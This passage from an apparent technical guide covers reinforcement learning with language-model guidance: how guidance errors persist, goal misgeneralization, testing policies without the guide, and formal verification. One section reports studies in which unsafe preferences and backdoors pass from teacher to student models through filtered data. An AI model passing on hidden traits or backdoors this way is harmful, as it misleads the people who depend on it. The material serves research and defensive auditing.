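The choice of subgoals is harder to undo. Suppose the guide rewarded the learner for picking up keys, and every training layout requires a key. After the bonus ends, a policy that collects keys whether or not they are useful gets the same reward as one that collects them only to reach the box. More training on the same layouts won't favor either policy. The learner needs some layouts in which collecting a key wastes time.

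Finally, by preventing failures, the guide can leave gaps in what the learner learns. If the guide always steered it away from lava, the learner may never have stood next to lava or learned how to get away. Unguided training can fill this gap only by letting the learner fail, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real machine. It also takes a long time if the danger is rare. If the situation arises in one of every 10,000 episodes, 1,000 unguided episodes have about a 10% chance of including it.

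### Why a convergence theorem gives little reassurance

The initial errors eventually vanish if every action is tried in every state infinitely often, as convergence theorems for methods such as Q-learning require. But a real training run is finite, and some errors fade much more slowly than others.

Suppose the learner reaches a particular state once in 100 episodes and chooses among seven actions. It acts at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Its usual action is worth 0.5, and it knows this. Another action is worth 0.8, but the guide disapproved of it, which left its estimate 1 too low, at −0.2. Each time the learner tries that action, it corrects a tenth of the remaining error, so after n tries the estimate is

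0.8 − 0.9ⁿ

This passes 0.5 after 12 tries. The learner tries the action only by accident, on one visit in 140, so the correction takes about 168,000 episodes on average. In a run of 10,000 unguided episodes, there is a 49% chance that the learner never tries the action.

If the guide makes the opposite mistake and approves of an action worth only 0.2, leaving the action's estimated value at 1.2, the correction also takes 12 tries. But the learner takes the action on nearly every visit because it looks best, so those tries take only about 1,250 episodes. After the guide is gone, wrong disapproval can therefore last over 100 times as long as wrong approval. While the guide is still active, wrong approval can outlast wrong disapproval. Huang and colleagues expected that, in theory, a learner with small false rewards would eventually converge, but they found that those rewards slowed its learning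 significantly.

This calculation assumes that each value is stored separately in a table. When a neural network is updated on one state, its estimates for similar states also change, which can speed up the correction or undo it.

The same caution applies to *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the influence of its guidance as becoming "asymptotically negligible". This describes the limit of endless training and doesn't bound the influence that remains when training stops. Even in the limit, a guarantee of the best return would not determine which of several behaviors that earn equal return the policy has, or what it does in layouts that never appeared in training.

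### What disappears with the model

A small control policy does not acquire some of the language model's useful abilities. It may learn the conclusions of the model's reasoning, but it cannot reason afresh at runtime. If the language model worked out that a blue door needs a blue key, and every door in training was blue, the policy may have learned only to take blue keys. The language model could still work out which key a red door needs.

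The policy also can't respond to new instructions. An operator can tell a language model to leave the door shut today, but a network whose only inputs are grid tiles can't take that instruction as input. Even a policy that accepts text will usually follow only the kinds of instructions it was trained on.

The policy also loses the language model's refusals. A language model may decline to help with a harmful request, but a policy with seven movement actions has no way to decline. A refusal during training may not discourage the behaviour either. If the software treats a refused query as "no opinion", the learner explores that situation without guidance and keeps whatever earns reward. An engineer who wants the policy to stop in certain situations has to give it a stop action and train it to use it.

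### When the guide sees more than the learner

A guide can give perfect advice and still teach a bad policy if it has information the learner lacks. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the resulting difference between guide and learner the imitation gap.

Suppose a box is behind one of two doors, the left one 70% of the time. Opening the correct door earns 1 and opening the other earns −1. The guide sees the whole map. The learner sees only two closed doors, but it can read a sign that gives the box's location, at a cost of 0.1. The average returns are:

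| Strategy | Return |
|---|---|
| Guide, which sees the box | 1.00 |
| Read the sign, then open the correct door | 0.90 |
| Always open the left door | 0.40 |
| Copy the guide without seeing the box | 0.16 |

The guide opens the left door in 70% of episodes and the right door in 30%. The two situations look identical to the learner, so the best copy it can produce opens the doors at random in those proportions. It is then correct with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which gives a return of 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. Weihs and colleagues prove the general rule, that a perfect imitator's action probabilities are the average of the teacher's over all the states that look the same to the imitator:

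π_copy(a|o) = E[π_guide(a|s), given that s looks like o]

The copy also never reads the sign, because the guide never needed to.

An off-policy learner that trains on the guide's records instead overestimates the value of opening a door. In those records, opening either door always earned 1, because the guide opened each door only when the box was behind it. The learner therefore values both doors at 1 and has no incentive to give up reward to read the sign. Once it acts alone, it soon earns less than 1 on average from the doors and lowers its estimates. It can then learn to read the sign if it still explores enough to try it.

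Further training may not correct the behaviour of a learner that has copied the guide. In Poisoned Doors, an example by Weihs and colleagues, one door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the learner must find by trial and error. Of the other doors, one gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions change in every episode. The teacher knows the positions and always opens the door worth 2. With four doors, a learner that copies the teacher without knowing the positions picks among the three uncoded doors at random and averages −2/3. It then has to unlearn this behaviour and still find the code, so it is worse off than a learner that never copied the teacher.

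Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary network to predict the teacher's action from the learner's observations. The learner mostly imitates the teacher where this prediction is close to the teacher's choice, and mostly learns from the reward elsewhere. In the sign example, the auxiliary network could only assign the doors probabilities of 70% and 30%, so the learner would rely more on the reward. Across 13 tasks, including grid worlds and simulated homes, ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two.

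An engineer can also close the information gap between the guide and the learner by giving the guide only what the learner observes, as Kadkol and Wong did with some of their programs, but the guide's advice may then be worse.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A learner can also pick up the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with PPO agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had apparently learned to move right. The researchers call this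 goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the reward in training.

Counting the coins collected can obscure the failure. In a replication called *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept running when it missed it.

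Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues closely resembles the box task. An agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to collect a key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. None of these experiments used a language model. A guide that gives a bonus for each key would probably make this failure more likely, because it directly rewards the wrong goal.

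More varied training helps with this problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour than the right one in only a share α of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible return and α ≤ ε (for example, α = 1% and ε = 2%), training could produce such a policy. The paper's theorem shows only that this can happen, and the outcome also depends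 on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

In their own grid worlds, ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% of these revealing levels in two environments and about 1% in a third. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the third environment, the only one for which they report testing this. This is evidence against relying on a long unguided phase alone to fix a wrong goal.

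An alternative to ordinary training is to train more often on levels where the policy has high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best possible return. This usually selects the levels that reveal misgeneralisation, and it prevented misgeneralisation in many cases where ordinary training failed. It works less well when the best return is hard to estimate. In a key-and-chest environment, the most flexible version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the learner's own attempts. The method also needs a correct reward in the revealing levels, so a faulty score from a language model could undermine it.

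### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All the inheritance described so far comes from data about the task. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. Software removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trained on the remaining lists becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

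Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student had the same base model, the pretrained network both started from. Their mathematical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer in tests on models with different starting weights.

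Later work shows that a teacher's bias transfers much more strongly when the student shares its base model, though some transfer can occur without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students of biased teachers with control students that trained on numbers from an unbiased model. With the same 160-million-parameter base model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points with the same base and 0.8 with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two larger models, Qwen and OLMo, and found no transfer between them in either direction.

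Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it occurred with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but vanished when they trained the full model. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training, though in a much smaller model, so an engineer can't count on full training to prevent it.

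The traits a student picks up from its teacher can matter for safety. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher that preferred an unsafe action completed safe tasks that did not call for that action. The researchers filtered the records of these tasks by keyword, but a student trained on the filtered records still acquired the preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only under a hidden condition, also transferred.

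Rewards can also carry traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model that preferred a particular animal scored them. The students trained with GRPO and received no text from the judge. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by a few percent, and Kim and Choi detected none with judges from a different model family. But judges that favoured rude or harsh answers also influenced what some students wrote.

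These findings matter most when the learner is also a language model, especially one with the same base as the guide. A small control network starts from random weights, reads tiles or sensor values and outputs movements. It shares no starting weights with the guide and has no concept of a favourite animal to shift. It can still copy the guide's visible habits, but an engineer can look for those in the training data. The risk may be greater when an engineer trains a new control network to copy an older one that began from the same random weights, because the explanation by Cloud and colleagues does not depend on language.

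### Tracing a behaviour to its source

If the finished policy does something suspicious, its weights will rarely reveal where the behaviour came from. The most direct way to find out is to retrain without one channel of guidance at a time:

1. Define the behaviour as something software can count, and measure it with the guide off. Start some tests in the situation where it occurs, since a weaker learner might never get that far.
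2. List every channel through which the guide acted, including pre-training data, stored answers and old records in the replay buffer.
3. Retrain with all the channels, then with each one neutralised in turn, and finally with no guide. Use the same set of random seeds each time.
4. Compare the runs in pairs that share a seed.

Neutralising a channel is better than switching it off, because switching it off also removes useful help and changes how far the learner gets. Tang and colleagues gave their controls a placebo teacher with the same base model and similar training but no favourite animal. Kim and Choi split the scores of two judges into a shared part and a part that differed. When they removed only the differing part, the transfer disappeared, which showed that the differing part had caused it.

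Suppose a learner in the box task often goes back for a spare key after opening the door. The audit might produce these invented results:

| Training | Episodes with the detour |
|---|---|
| All channels | 60% |
| Neutral pre-training data | 58% |
| Subgoal bonus for the first key only | 15% |
| Neutral teacher loss | 57% |
| No guide | 12% |

The bonus for extra keys is the source of the detour here. If every version with a guide had still made the detour in about 60% of episodes, two channels might be producing the same habit, and the engineer should train with one channel at a time. If the unguided learner had also made the detour in 60% of episodes, the guide would probably not be the cause, and the next step would be to vary the layouts.

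One pair of runs is not enough to show that a channel has an effect. If it has none, six pairs will all differ in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time, and five pairs about 6%. Subtle effects need more pairs. Kim and Choi used at least 16 for each effect they established, because changes unrelated to the judge's animal varied more than the effect. The engineer should also measure related behaviours, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can affect similar traits in the student.

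Training the five versions in the table with six seeds each requires 30 runs. Engineers can reduce the computation by saving the learner and its replay buffer just before each channel starts, then retraining from that point. For GuidedSAC's walking robot, this would avoid repeating the first 700,000 steps. They should also save every answer from the guide during the original training, because a new query may return a different answer and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of an audit.

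## Testing the policy without its guide

Engineers can trace a behaviour to its source only after someone has noticed it, ideally before deployment. Catching it that early requires tests in which the policy runs without the language model. The tests work best in a fixed order, because a low failure rate in simulation means little if the robot then runs a different build of the software.

### Freeze the policy and compare the builds

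The engineer starts by freezing and recording everything that determines an action. The network's weights are the obvious part, but the same weights can produce different actions if any of these change:

- the scaling of the inputs, which many training programs keep adjusting as new data arrive
- any mask, limit or filter between the network's output and the executed action
- the choice between sampling from the action probabilities and always taking the likeliest action (greedy selection)
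- the memory of a policy that uses past observations, including when it resets
- the software version and the precision of the numbers

Suppose the training software subtracts a mean of 4 metres from each distance and divides the result by a standard deviation of 2 metres. A wall 5 metres away then enters the network as 0.5. If the runtime build omits the scaling, the network receives 5, which represented a wall 14 metres away during training.

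Greedy selection, which always takes the most probable action, can remove occasional random mistakes, but it can also leave an agent stuck. If a policy facing a wall gives 60% to moving forward and 40% to turning, sampling frees the agent within a few steps, while greedy selection keeps it moving into the wall until time runs out. He, Gao and colleagues sample decisions in training and use a fixed rule in evaluation (*LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, 2026), while Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues sample in both (*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2026). Either approach works if the tests and the deployed system use the same rule.

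The engineer feeds several thousand logged observations through both the training build and the runtime build and compares the outputs. If the policy samples its actions, the engineer should compare the action probabilities, because two samples can differ by chance. Continuous actions will show tiny rounding differences, so the engineer sets a tolerance in advance and investigates anything larger. A policy with memory has to be tested on whole episodes in their original order. The log should also include observations from unguided runs, because guided training may not have reached the states where the builds disagree.

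Scoring also needs care. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with a bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, and tested the policies without it. In one set of runs, the return logged during training was 31.8 because it included the bonus, but the environment's own reward in testing was 0.06. They left another run out of the averages because it had saved only its initial weights. One simulator could change the traffic at every reset even when the scenario's random seed stayed the same, so they fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each episode.

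### Turn off every channel

The test for reliance on hints removes the guide's inputs to the policy. A full guidance-off evaluation also removes all of the guide's interventions in the policy's actions.

Suppose the learner tries to step off a cliff on 2% of its visits to the edge, and the guide overrides 95% of those mistakes. In 10,000 training visits, the learner makes 200 mistakes and the guide catches 190, so the training log shows 10 falls. After the guide is removed, the same policy falls 200 times in 10,000 visits. The training log shows only how well the policy and the guide perform together.

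The engineer can find this problem early if the log stores the learner's proposed action next to the executed one. The log then shows all 200 mistakes, including the 190 that were corrected and the 10 that led to falls. Testing the learner at the cliff without guidance would confirm the problem quickly, since there is a 95% chance of at least one fall in 150 visits.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found a similar gap with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. During training, a safety filter used a model of the drone's motion to correct actions that would lead to a violation. About 0.2% of training steps broke a limit with the filter, compared with 83% without it. When they removed the filter for testing, every policy broke the limits. For policies trained with a mild penalty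 for needing correction, the return also fell, from 214 to 31 out of a possible 250. With a penalty ten times as large, the average return was 211 with or without the filter, so a test that recorded only the return would have missed that the drone still broke the limits without it.

Removing an action mask can hurt performance even more. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, using a mask that allowed only valid ones. One agent's return fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when the mask was removed, while an agent trained without a mask reached 43.9. They argue that the masked agent never experiences an invalid action, so nothing trains its network to recognize when an action such as descending a staircase is possible. When they also trained the network to predict which actions are valid and used its predictions as the mask, the agent reached 43.2.

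The loss is sometimes smaller. In an earlier test on a strategy game, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) reported a drop from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. These three studies used hand-built filters and masks, but a language model that overrides or masks actions could hide the same weaknesses.

Removing a guide gradually helps the agent act safely without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) compares ways of switching off a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. Averaged over six tasks, agents had 502 violations after learning when the shield was removed suddenly, 5 when it was phased out, and 1,023 when they had never had one. A designer can instead keep the same filter in training and deployment, as *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026)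 does, but the filter is then part of the system being tested.

### Compare the states that the policy visits

The figure of 200 falls applies only if the learner visits the cliff as often without the guide as with it. If the guide was also steering it away from the cliff, the unguided learner might go there three times as often and fall 600 times.

Small differences in behaviour compound over an episode. If the unguided policy has a 1% chance at each step of choosing differently from the guided one, the chance of at least one difference in 200 steps is

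1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The two paths diverge at most this often, because some different actions lead to the same place.

Imitation learning has a standard bound on the resulting harm. Let an episode last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the average chance that the learner disagrees with the guide in the states that the guide visits. The chance of a first disagreement during the episode is then at most Tε. After it, the learner may be in unfamiliar territory and pay the full cost for up to T steps. Multiplying the two gives

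learner's expected cost ≤ guide's expected cost + T²ε

Doubling the episode length quadruples the extra term. With T = 200 and ε = 0.01, the extra term is 400, which is uninformative because an episode's total loss can't exceed 200. With ε = 0.0001, it is 4.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a mistake. If ε instead measures mistakes in the states that the learner itself visits, and recovering from each mistake loses at most u in reward, the total loss is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. This is a good reason to let the learner practise alone, although it can't recover from some mistakes, such as falling off a cliff.

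To compare the states the policy visits with and without the guide, the engineer runs it both ways from the same starting points and groups the states by coarse features, such as which room the agent is in, whether it holds the key and how close it is to danger. Groups that are common without the guide but were rare in training deserve the most attention. For example, if the agent spends 0.1% of its steps beside lava in training but 2% without the guide, it has had little training there relative to the time it will spend there.

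Late interventions leave a gap in the training records that these counts can miss. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe robots that someone stops just before a collision. The last recorded state looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. They call such states "safe-yet-infeasible", and a learner trained on the records may treat them as harmless. Their method, PROCO, uses a language model to write a function that flags dangerous states with some margin, and a learned model of the robot's motion to simulate what could have happened next. An engineer with a simulator can test directly whether the policy fails in such states by restarting the simulator at each point where the guide intervened, with the guide off.

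### How much a clean test proves

If the policy fails in a share p of episodes, it gets through n independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

3,000 episodes without a failure support a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about three million such episodes. A single failure in 3,000 episodes raises the limit to about 0.16%.

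The calculation assumes that the test episodes are independent draws from the conditions the policy will meet in use. If the 3,000 episodes consist of 30 layouts, each repeated 100 times with little variation, the effective number is close to 30 and the limit on the failure rate is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the software detects every failure and that the policy stays frozen. Engineers often change the policy after each failure and test it again. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-episode test. If an engineer tests 14 such policies, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes. Each new version needs fresh test episodes, and the report on the final version should include the number of earlier versions that failed.

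Small samples also exaggerate differences. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tests the same kind of CLIP-trained policy as Tetteh and Fleming on a car that must avoid hazards, using 20 episodes per training run. One run had no catastrophic episodes (those exceeding four times the permitted cost), but 20 clean episodes are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Across six runs per method, catastrophic episodes fell from nine (8%) without CLIP to six (5%) with it. Tetteh and Fleming used 200 episodes per run and found rates of 13.2% without CLIP and 12.7% with it. They also found that this simulator has no working way to set the random seed, so the two methods had not faced the same episodes.

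### Look for failures deliberately

Most episodes in a random test cover easy situations. Suppose the cliff appears in one episode out of 100. Then 3,000 episodes include only about 30 visits, and a policy that falls on 2% of visits has a 55% chance of never falling during the test. Its overall failure rate is 0.02%, so the 0.1% limit is correct, but the engineer would learn little about the cliff.

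A stress test starts every episode at the edge. If the policy doesn't fall in 3,000 of these episodes, its chance of falling each time it visits the edge is at most 0.1%. If one ordinary episode in 100 includes a visit, the chance of falling in an ordinary episode is at most 0.001%. This calculation relies on starting positions that resemble real approaches to the edge, and on an estimate of how often the unguided policy goes there.

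Importance sampling extends the idea to conditions that vary at random. The engineer makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and gives each failure a weight to compensate:

weight = probability in real use ÷ probability in the test

Suppose a strong gust occurs in one of every 1,000 real episodes but in half of 2,000 test episodes. Each failure in a gust then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of the 1,000 gusty episodes fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/2,000 = 0.005%. Testing with gusts at their real frequency would take 20,000 episodes on average to produce one such failure. Any error in the assumed frequency of gusts carries over to the estimate, which also leaves out dangers that the test never generates.

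Another method, splitting, suits failures that develop in stages. The engineer saves the simulator's state whenever the agent comes within, say, two metres of the edge, and restarts many copies from there to see how many come within one metre. If a tenth of episodes reach the two-metre mark, a tenth of the copies reach the one-metre mark and a tenth of those fall, the failure rate is one in 1,000. The copies need different random numbers, or they will all do the same thing.

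The policy's own confidence is a poor way to choose difficult cases. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow written directions through buildings, measures how well different signals predict collisions, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. In positions where the agent had not already been stuck, signals from the policies scored 0.48 to 0.65, while measured distance to nearby surfaces scored 0.71 to 0.85.

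A learned adversary can search for failures, but a low success rate may only mean that the adversary is weak. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) trains one to create situations in which a ship's collision-avoidance system fails. The adversary caused collisions in 68% of episodes with the original system and in 19% with a modified one. After more training with ships that turned either way to avoid a collision, it reached 55%. An adversary trained against the guided policy should therefore be trained again after the guide is removed. Because the adversary picks difficult situations, its success rate doesn't estimate how often the policy will fail in use.

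### Change the conditions

The limits so far apply only to the conditions tested. A study by He and colleagues is a good template for testing other conditions, although their language model stays in the system at runtime. They trained controllers for motorway entrances in a simplified traffic model, then froze them and tested them in a simulator that follows individual vehicles. The 300 test scenarios were split equally among new examples of familiar traffic patterns, unfamiliar patterns, and scenarios with larger disturbances and forecast errors. Reporting the three groups separately makes it easier to see which kind of change causes a drop in performance.

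In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did the same for a driving policy that used language models only in training, where a vision-language model assessed risky scenes and influenced the reward. In the town used for training, the policy completed 57% of test routes, the best result of 12 methods. In four unfamiliar towns it completed about 6% on average, while a policy trained with a hand-written reward completed 14%. Doubling the number of other vehicles in the familiar town reduced the completion rate from 57% to 33%.

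In all four new towns, the policy had the lowest speed on impact, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for the two methods the team compared it with. But in three of the four it collided more often than either of them. With ten routes and three training runs per town, some of these differences may be chance. The team concludes that the policy's safety advantage persisted, but the safest reading is that its collisions were milder. An engineer should report collision frequency and severity separately.

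### From simulator to hardware

A policy's inputs change when it moves from simulation to a real machine. The driving policy in *DriveVLM-RL* receives an overhead map that the simulator draws from its perfect record of every road and vehicle. A real car would have to build that map from its sensors, with errors that the policy has never seen. Ma and colleagues anticipated this problem in *ExploRLLM*. Running the object detector during training was too slow, so they trained their robot arm on the objects' true positions with random noise added, then used the detector in evaluation. Random noise imitates small position errors but not a detector that misses an object. Engineers can test how a policy handles missed objects by replaying recorded detector output, including its failures.

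The physics also differs between simulation and the real drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far the drone was from where their model had predicted it would be one step later. The largest gap was 0.02 in simulation and 0.13 on the real drone, but the two tests used different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Because the real measurements included many outliers, they designed the filter for gaps of only up to 0.05. The real flights went well, though there were only five per setting. The filter stayed on, so the flights provide no evidence about how the policies fly without it.

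Delays missing from the simulator also matter. The policy in *DriveVLM-RL* averaged about 14.5 km/h on its test routes, and at that speed a car travels 40 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the camera and computer add that much delay, the policy will brake 40 centimetres late.

To transfer the policy to hardware cautiously, the engineer can first replay real sensor recordings through the runtime build, then run the policy on the machine and record its choices while a person or a conventional controller drives. After that, the policy can act at low speed in a cleared area. Clean episodes in simulation don't count toward the failure rate on hardware, where thirty clean runs support a rate of at most about 10%.

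### A policy can match its training and still be unsafe

Build comparisons and guidance-off scores check whether the policy still behaves as it did in training, but that behaviour may not have been safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward on a grid with lava but broke the safety rule throughout training. A perfect copy of that agent would pass every comparison with its training behaviour. But if a policy takes a longer route around the cliff once its guide is gone, it fails the comparison even though it may be safer.

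Three recent studies of training-only guidance report violations as well as task performance. The baselines are the same learner without CLIP for Tetteh and Fleming, an older CLIP-based reward for *DriveVLM-RL*, and the strongest of three pairings with an existing algorithm for PROCO:

| Test | Task performance, baseline → guided | Violations, baseline → guided |
|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming, large map and dense traffic | Return −653 → −468 | Catastrophic episodes 31.6% → 19.4% |
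| Tetteh and Fleming, small map and light traffic | Return −307 → −845 | Catastrophic episodes 14.0% → 32.7% |
| *DriveVLM-RL*, familiar town | Success 40% → 57% | Collisions per drive 0.10 → 0.20, impact speed 10.1 → 1.8 km/h |
| PROCO, average of 17 tasks | Scaled reward 0.50 → 0.14 | Scaled cost 10.70 → 0.60 |

Tetteh and Fleming found that the same method made driving safer in one setting and more dangerous in another, and they could not identify the cause. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because two sets of policies they trained with the same settings had catastrophe rates that differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points.

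A policy can also reduce its violations by doing less. In dense traffic, 29% of the guided policies' episodes had no safety cost and almost no return, compared with 5% for the baseline, so part of the improvement may come from cars that barely moved. One baseline in *DriveVLM-RL* had no collisions, but its average speed was 0.08 km/h. PROCO greatly reduced safety cost but also reward, and its definition of a safe result appears to allow about ten unsafe steps per episode.

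*Successful but Unsafe* counts "clean" successes, in which the agent finishes without a collision. If a policy finishes 900 of 1,000 episodes but hits something in 80 of those 900, its success rate is 90% and its clean success rate is 82%. Before testing begins, the engineer should set the required clean success rate and the highest acceptable rate of serious violations, based on the harm a failure would cause in use.

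## Proving limits on the policy and guarding it at runtime

Tests can bound the failure rate only for conditions like the ones they sample. When the deployed system is a small network with fixed weights, engineers can also try to prove statements about every state in a mathematical model of the environment. Such a proof stays valid until someone changes the network or the software around it. It holds regardless of the training method, so it also covers errors the policy learned from the language model's guidance.

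Proofs are most useful for long runs, because small risks accumulate. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of an accident at each step, its chance of at least one accident in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk of about 0.001% per step.

### Checking every state the policy can reach

In practice the risk differs from state to state. Probabilistic model checking handles this with a model that lists the possible next states for each action and their probabilities. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, used it to check a policy for maintaining three bridges on a shared budget:

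1. Start from the initial state and query the policy for its action.
2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Repeat for each new state until no more appear.
4. Compute the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

Let x_n(s) be the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps from s. It is always 1 if s is unsafe. For a safe state, x₀ is 0 and

x_n(s) = Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, π(s)) x_{n−1}(s′)

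In the example with a constant risk, this becomes x_n = 0.001 + 0.999 x_{n−1}, which gives 0.1% after one step, 0.1999% after two and 63% after 1,000.

The full bridge model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The policy picks one action per state, so the part it can reach has only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and checking it took 51 seconds. The computed chance that a bridge fails within 20 years was 3.55%, although the best possible policy would have no failures. Gross also altered the policy's input so that the plan always appeared to be in its last four years. The failure probability rose to 7.5%, which suggests that the policy neglects maintenance when later failures won't count.

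The method needs a finite set of states and actions and a policy without memory. The result applies to the network together with everything between it and the environment. For example, if the bridge policy picks a repair that the budget can't cover, the simulator substitutes the first affordable option on a list. The 3.55% would not apply to a deployed version without that substitution.

The model is usually the largest source of uncertainty. Gross constructed many of the bridge probabilities artificially, so 3.55% is exact for the model but is weak evidence about real bridges. If the true risk per step in the earlier example were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the risk over 1,000 steps would be 86%. A policy can also be optimal in the model while relying on questionable information. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy that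 reached the best possible survival rate in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy relied mostly on earlier doses and much less on the patient's changing condition, which may not work for other patients.

### Proofs over continuous ranges

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so engineers track ranges instead of single states. To check the network alone, a tool calculates the range of possible outputs for each neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2, its output must lie between 0.6 and 1.2. Over many layers these ranges become too wide, because simple interval arithmetic does not account for how neurons' values depend on one another. The tool then splits the inputs into smaller ranges and repeats the calculation.

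This can prove, for example, that the policy never chooses "forward" when an edge is less than 1.2 metres away. Proving that the robot never falls also requires a model of its motion. Suppose a robot starts 4.0 to 4.2 metres from the edge, moves 0.9 to 1.1 metres per step, and stops for good once it is closer than 1.2 metres. Its possible distances are:

| Step | Distance from the edge |
|---|---|
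| 0 | 4.0 to 4.2 m |
| 1 | 2.9 to 3.3 m |
| 2 | 1.8 to 2.4 m |
| 3 | 0.7 to 1.5 m, and the robot stops if it is below 1.2 m |
| 4 | 0.1 to 1.2 m, and the robot has stopped in every case |

The robot can't fall, however long it runs, as long as it moves the way the proof assumes. But if a wet floor lets it slide 1.3 metres in one step, it can go from 1.2 metres before the edge to 10 centimetres past it. The proof about the robot would then no longer apply, even though the proof about the network would still be correct.

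Tools cannot, in general, calculate the reachable states exactly, so they use ranges that are slightly too large. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) explain in *VESPA* that a "safe" verdict is then a proof, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. They checked policies for Cart Pole, the balancing task. None of the policies with nearly the maximum return could be proved safe for 200 steps, and the proof for one of them reached only 27 steps.

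A failed proof can guide further training. König and colleagues started half of the new training episodes in regions that led to the violations. The average proof length rose from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. On a version of Mountain Car, 53 of 60 runs ended with a policy that provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. The method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) instead searches backwards from the violation for an earlier moment when a different action would have kept the system safe, then changes the controller only in the affected regions. It requires a controller that divides the states into finitely many regions and takes one action in each.

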